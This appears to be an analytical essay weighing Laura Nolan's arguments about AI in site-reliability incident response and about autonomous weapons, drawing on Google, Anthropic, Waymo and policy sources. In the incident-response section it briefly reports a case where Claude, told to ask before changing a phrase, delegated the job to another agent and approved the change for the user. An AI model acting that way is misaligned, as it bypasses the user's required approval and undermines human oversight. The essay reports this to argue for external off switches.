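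A study of nurses supports her concern. Reed describes it in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* from the point of view of an incident manager at the financial company Chime. Nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If every case were at one of these extremes, the AI would do more harm than good once it misled nurses in about a third of cases. The nurses also did better when the AI gave only an explanation than when it gave a recommendation. Nursing is very different from running servers, but the finding closely matches Nolan's advice.

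*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google tool that gives engineers a single likely cause of an incident and suggests how to verify it. Nolan warned about this kind of specific suggestion, but in controlled comparisons on Google's own incidents, the tool cut the average time needed to limit the damage by 10%. That average could still include a few incidents that a wrong lead made much longer. Google reports a larger cut, about 44%, from AI-built dashboards that gather the relevant evidence for an incident. These are closer to Nolan's idea of an amplifier. The two figures cover different sets of incidents, so they do not prove that evidence works better than suggestions.

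Google also has an agent, AI Operator, that investigates alerts and chooses a remedy. It fixes minor incidents by itself and needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. It has run on thousands of incidents, but that figure doesn't show how often its diagnoses were correct. Google has in effect adopted most of Nolan's design rules. The agent cannot change anything directly. A separate control system rehearses each action, checks it against fixed safety rules and refers it to a person if the risk looks high. Engineers can read the agent's reasoning as it works, and a "Red Button" pauses all agents at once.

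Such an agent might well have done better than Slack's scaling rules, because Google's risk check accounts for other incidents in progress. It would still have had to work over a failing network without the usual dashboards, and it would have been one more controller interacting with the others. Papapanagiotou and colleagues themselves list cascading failures among the dangers of using AI in operations.

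### Does the human always know more?

In 2023 Nolan told The VOID podcast that the human is "always going to know more than the software". She was talking about tools such as autoscalers, and on 4 January 2021 Slack's engineers knew something crucial that its scaling rules left out. But her own doubts about letting a person choose a leader on a damaged network suggest that "always" was too strong even then.

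Language models have weakened the claim further. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes using Claude to investigate incidents at Anthropic, the company that makes it. On New Year's Eve 2025, some requests were failing with internal errors. Claude traced them to the code that processes images, then found about 200 accounts that were each sending exactly 22 images. They belonged to a group of about 4,000 similar accounts, which someone had been creating at nine a minute. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated it as an ordinary bug and would not have called in the account abuse team.

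Claude did much worse on another recurring problem. Anthropic's servers keep partly processed prompts in a cache, and if they lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again. On a graph, requests appear to double when the errors begin. Claude repeatedly diagnosed too much traffic and recommended more servers, and Palcuie had to correct it six or seven times. Claude lacked the local experience that Nolan calls metis. Engineers can write down the answer to this problem, but Claude may still confuse cause and correlation in the next one. Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but not yet able to replace the engineers on call.

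Palcuie expects models to keep improving, and he cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR measures how long tasks take people, then finds the longest tasks each model can complete at least half the time. That length has been growing exponentially, so his verdict may soon be out of date. But engineers often have to act on a diagnosis during an outage before they can confirm it, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for an action that could take down a service.

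Reed describes an incident in which engineers asked an AI to translate a small piece of code into a programming language their team barely knew. The result had no tests, the engineers struggled to review it, and it caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the original incident two to three times as long. In another case, a user told Claude to ask before changing a phrase. Claude passed the job to a second agent and then approved the change on the user's behalf. An off switch is therefore safer if it is outside the agent, as in Google's design, than if it is an instruction the agent has to follow.

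The sceptics accept some uses of AI. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), on his blog Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein is happy for AI to collect the material for an incident report but objects to its writing the report. Reed recalls an incident that happened because somebody had come back from holiday, and he thinks no AI summary would have picked up that cause. Palcuie has Claude write drafts, but he finds it poor at explaining causes and tells it to mark uncertain points for a person to resolve. These objections matter for Nolan's advice because she wants engineers to learn from one another's reports.

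Operators' skills are harder to protect. In her "mission control" slides, Nolan recommends giving operators time to stay familiar with the work that automation has taken over. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that do not scale, and want engineers to design limits on what agents can do. Palcuie worries that junior engineers will no longer learn from easy incidents and so be unprepared for hard ones. He has a point, because AI Operator hands an incident to a human when it cannot find the cause. Until agents can handle those cases too, Google will need engineers who have kept in practice.

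## Why does she distrust autonomous weapons, and does the argument hold?

In her 2019 campaign essay, Nolan wrote that engineers could already build a robot that kills, but not a safe one. She argued that testing cannot find every bug, attackers can get into any computer, and people can fool image recognition. She also argued that war differs from the conditions in which a system learned, and that a human who approves each attack is a weak safeguard. Some of these claims have held up much better than others.

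### Can testing make a weapon safe?

A program's state is everything it is tracking at one moment, such as its position, its fuel and whether the last message arrived. Each extra variable multiplies the number of possible states. A program with 10 on/off settings has 1,024 states, and one with 30 has about 1.07 billion. A computer that checked a million states a second would need 18 minutes to check every state of the program with 30 settings, and more than 36,000 years for one with 60. Nolan writes that engineers get around this by starting each test from a fresh, predictable state, so they never see much of what the program might do later.

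Nolan told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when many parts interact. For example, five drones with 10 on/off settings each have about 1.1 quadrillion combined states.

Her arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to an airliner's autopilot. Engineers do not have to test every state if they can show that the program never reaches the dangerous ones. For example, a small separate program could block any shot outside a marked area, and engineers could check that program thoroughly. Nolan accepts that methods exist for building safety-critical software but doubts that they extend to autonomous systems. For weapons that attack people she has a good case, because engineers can define "outside the marked area" exactly, but nobody has an equally exact definition of who may lawfully be attacked.

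Armies also test weapons far more strictly than companies test websites. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get an operator's input. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires repeating both reviews. If a web company had to review its autoscalers this way, it would rarely change them. A Department of Defense guidebook (2026) recommends continuous testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

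But the rules have gaps. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the earlier directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while the new one requires only "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive allows waivers and does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. There is also pressure to move faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that a November 2026 memo aims to reform the Pentagon's slow approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

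### Hackers, disguises and unfamiliar conditions

Nolan wrote in 2019 that attackers had already hacked remotely piloted drones. She thought autonomous weapons would be worse because nobody would be directly controlling them, so an intruder could change a weapon's behaviour without anyone noticing at first. Remotely piloted drones do depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam or take over. A drone that chooses its own targets can work without a link, which removes that weakness, but then its owners cannot tell it to stop.

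An enemy can also attack a weapon through its camera. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye and colleagues at MIT printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that made a Google image classifier label it a rifle from most angles. Taniel Yusef, a researcher who testified alongside Nolan, explained to the Lords committee how such a program can go wrong. It gives every label a score and picks the highest, so if a picture of a cat scores 100 for "cat" and 150 for "dog", the program labels it "dog". Yusef feared that after an attack on civilians, people would defer to the program's result because its arithmetic was correct.

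Image recognition has improved a lot since 2019, but it is still a weak point. Small changes to a picture, even accidental ones, can change a model's answer, and a weapon's camera would have to work in smoke, rain and mud.

Nolan's claim about training conditions needs more revision. She told The Guardian in 2019 that engineers can only really test autonomous weapons in combat zones, according to Computing's *Autonomous weapons could 'accidentally' start the next world war, warns ex-Google engineer*. In 2023 she told the Lords that combat datasets "do not really exist". But Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022, enough to train and test software on many tanks.

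People are harder to identify as targets. Nolan asked in The Guardian how a machine would tell an 18-year-old combatant from an 18-year-old hunting rabbits. More video may not help much, because often nobody ever establishes whether the person filmed was a combatant or a hunter. She also told the Internet Health Report in 2022 that engineers could already build drones that track people down by their faces, but that facial recognition was not accurate enough for that use.

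### The person who approves the attack

Nolan has little confidence that a person would reject the software's mistakes, because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a computer suggests. The week before she testified, she had put a bug into her own code by accepting a change that ChatGPT wrongly suggested when reviewing it. She told the Lords committee that eliminating automation bias was "probably a pipe dream". She said people are especially poor at supervising a machine that is usually right, because the work is so boring.

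Her military example is Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In March 2003 a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile and that the crew had about a minute to decide. Nolan writes that operators' overconfidence has been cited as a factor in several Patriot friendly-fire incidents.

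Patriot is an awkward example for Nolan, because she does not want to ban missile defences. She told The Guardian they were "under full human control", but that control did not prevent a Patriot from shooting down the Tornado and killing its crew. Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, reminded her fellow witness Yusef that some ships' defences have to act faster than a human can decide. Nolan gave a better reason for the exemption in 2023, when she said that the people operating such a system are usually next to it and "can look out the window", whereas a roaming weapon chooses targets somewhere its operators cannot see. The US directive likewise exempts supervised local defences from senior review if they attack only objects. But it also exempts some weapons that are not at the base they protect, and Nolan's reason would not justify exempting those.

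In her 2020 essay on Project Convergence, a three-week US Army exercise, Nolan examined a system that kept a human in the process. The army was building what it called an "AI enabled kill web", which combined drone reconnaissance with other data, showed threats on a digital map and linked them to weapons. Soldiers could launch a drone's missiles from a smartphone app, and the army boasted of detecting a target and firing on it within 20 seconds. Nolan asked whether anyone could make a sound decision in that time or would just press an "I-believe button".

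The parts of the system worried her too. A new pod could plug into a drone without "time-consuming safety recertifications", and the army admitted that it had not fielded the network for such uses. A Pentagon advisory board had recently recommended that every military AI system have a well-defined use and be tested for it. In her engineering writing, Nolan describes systems accidents, in which sound parts combine badly. Engineers who join parts in a hurry create many opportunities for such accidents.

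She also found no public discussion of human factors, such as what operators learned about the software's shortcomings or whether they had enough context to decide. This is weaker evidence than the rest, since the army may have discussed human factors privately. An exercise is also a sensible place to test new combinations, and 20 seconds was the army's best time rather than a limit on every decision. Nolan's concern about incentives is harder to answer. If a unit's goal is to shorten the time between detection and destruction, a soldier who stops to check may get no credit for it. Even the stricter 2023 directive might not have required senior review of this system, because a weapon is probably only semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need that review.

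Operators could judge a suggestion better if the software explained it. In 2019 Nolan wrote that explainable AI had "yet to yield any real progress" and might never do so, but that assessment is now out of date. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found millions of features, or patterns of activity, in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Many matched recognisable concepts. When the researchers greatly amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. But they were studying a language model, and a list of features would not tell a soldier within 20 seconds why targeting software had picked a particular house. In *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (2026), Overton warns that military targeting is using more AI even as AI systems become harder to understand.

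Campaigners therefore insist on meaningful human control, with enough time and context for each decision. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a Red Cross statement, uses the same term. The US directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and British policy for "context-appropriate human involvement". Yusef objected that the British wording leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

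Nolan's own objection is that a commander cannot foresee the harm to civilians if the weapon chooses the time and place of an attack. The law of war requires the commander to judge whether that expected harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. The weapon cannot assess the gain, because that depends on the wider campaign. A commander could give each type of target a value in advance, but the value would soon be out of date. For example, destroying a bridge may be vital at first but pointless a few days later, once the enemy has crossed it.

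In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons but did not settle whether it would be binding (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), but the United States opposed this and Russia rejected the word "negotiate".

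### Many machines in one place

Nolan also told The Guardian that the likelihood of a disaster is in proportion to how many of these machines are in an area at once. If faults are unrelated and each drone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a wrongful attack on any given day, 100 drones will make one every ten days on average. But drones of the same model run the same software, so an unusual condition could trigger the same flaw in all of them at once. If that happens on one day in 1,000, the average is still 100 wrongful attacks in 1,000 days, but all 100 happen on the same day.

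On Screaming in the Cloud she described a proposal to limit how much force one autonomous weapon, or all those in a region, could use. If the 100 drones could make only five attacks between them before a person renewed their permission, the shared flaw would cause five wrongful attacks instead of 100. The cap would work even if nobody had foreseen the flaw.

A shared cap would be hard to enforce in battle. The drones would have to keep a common count over a network that the enemy was trying to jam, and Nolan explains in her textbook chapter how hard it is for machines to agree over an unreliable network. Sending fewer drones, or giving each one less ammunition, would be a cruder cap that needs no network. The general policy in the US directive limits the time and area of an attack but sets no ceiling on the combined force of a group.

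The cap might also help with what she called a "flash war", which autonomous weapons could start by accident. For instance, two sides' weapons might respond to each other before anyone could intervene. This has not happened, and it would require both sides to give their weapons considerable freedom to retaliate.

### Would autonomy spare civilians?

Supporters of autonomy point to how badly people behave in war. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations who is critical of the argument, summarised it for the Lords committee: humans have such a poor record of obeying the rules that a machine would not have to be very good to beat it. A machine can also take risks that a soldier cannot. If losing a drone costs only money, the drone can hold its fire and move closer for a better look. Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Benjamin Tallis of the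 defence company Helsing compared autonomy to the way commanders already delegate limited tasks to people.

Nolan replied on the podcast with a distinction from *Drone*, a book by Grégoire Chamayou. Accuracy can mean hitting what you aim at, keeping the explosion small, or choosing the right target. She said that militaries had solved the first problem long ago with laser guidance, and that autonomy could not shrink an explosion. She argued that autonomy could help only with choosing targets, which military handbooks describe as full of grey areas and judgement, and that computers are bad at those.

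In her reply, Nolan underestimates what autonomy could do. Jamming can spoil the aim of a weapon that relies on satellite signals or a remote pilot, and software that steers the last stretch by camera can restore its aim. Better aim may allow a smaller warhead. Software could also help with target selection without choosing anyone to kill, by calling off a strike when the camera picks up a child. A weapon with such a veto could still meet the campaigners' standard, because a person would make every decision to attack. Nolan's reply is therefore strongest against weapons that select people by themselves. She told the Lords that the main question for regulation was whether such systems should be able to target humans.

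ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), from the committee of experts to which Nolan belongs, says autonomous weapons are likely to cause more civilian harm. Settling the matter would require figures on how often people and machines attack the wrong target under similar conditions. Militaries do not publish such figures, but some comparable ones exist for cars.

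### Cars and aircraft

In 2019 Nolan wrote that research on safety-critical autonomous systems was "in its infancy" and that the problem might be unsolvable. Driverless cars have since shown that engineers can solve a good deal of it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) estimates that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. These results are hard to reconcile with Yusef's statement to the Lords in 2023 that driverless cars had very high death rates. However, Waymo was studying its own cars, and 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths, because American drivers would cause fewer than one on average over that distance.

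Airliners are also highly automated and very safe, but a design flaw can affect every plane of the same model. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight-control program that relied on a single sensor contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet.

Waymo had a fleet-wide failure on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. That day, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars waited and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service. The failure closely resembles the outages Nolan describes in her engineering work, and the cars' average safety record would not have predicted it.

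Armed drones that needed permission to fire could get stuck in the same way. If 100 of them each found a target at once, and five operators took a minute over each decision, the last drone would wait 20 minutes. Even with one operator per drone, the wait would be a minute, so an army that wanted to fire within 20 seconds would have to make its operators decide faster or stop asking them. A stalled car blocks a junction, but a drone waiting for an answer has not killed anyone, so the delay is acceptable for most attacks. It is much harder to accept when a missile is heading for a ship, which is why the exemption for missile defences is so difficult to avoid.
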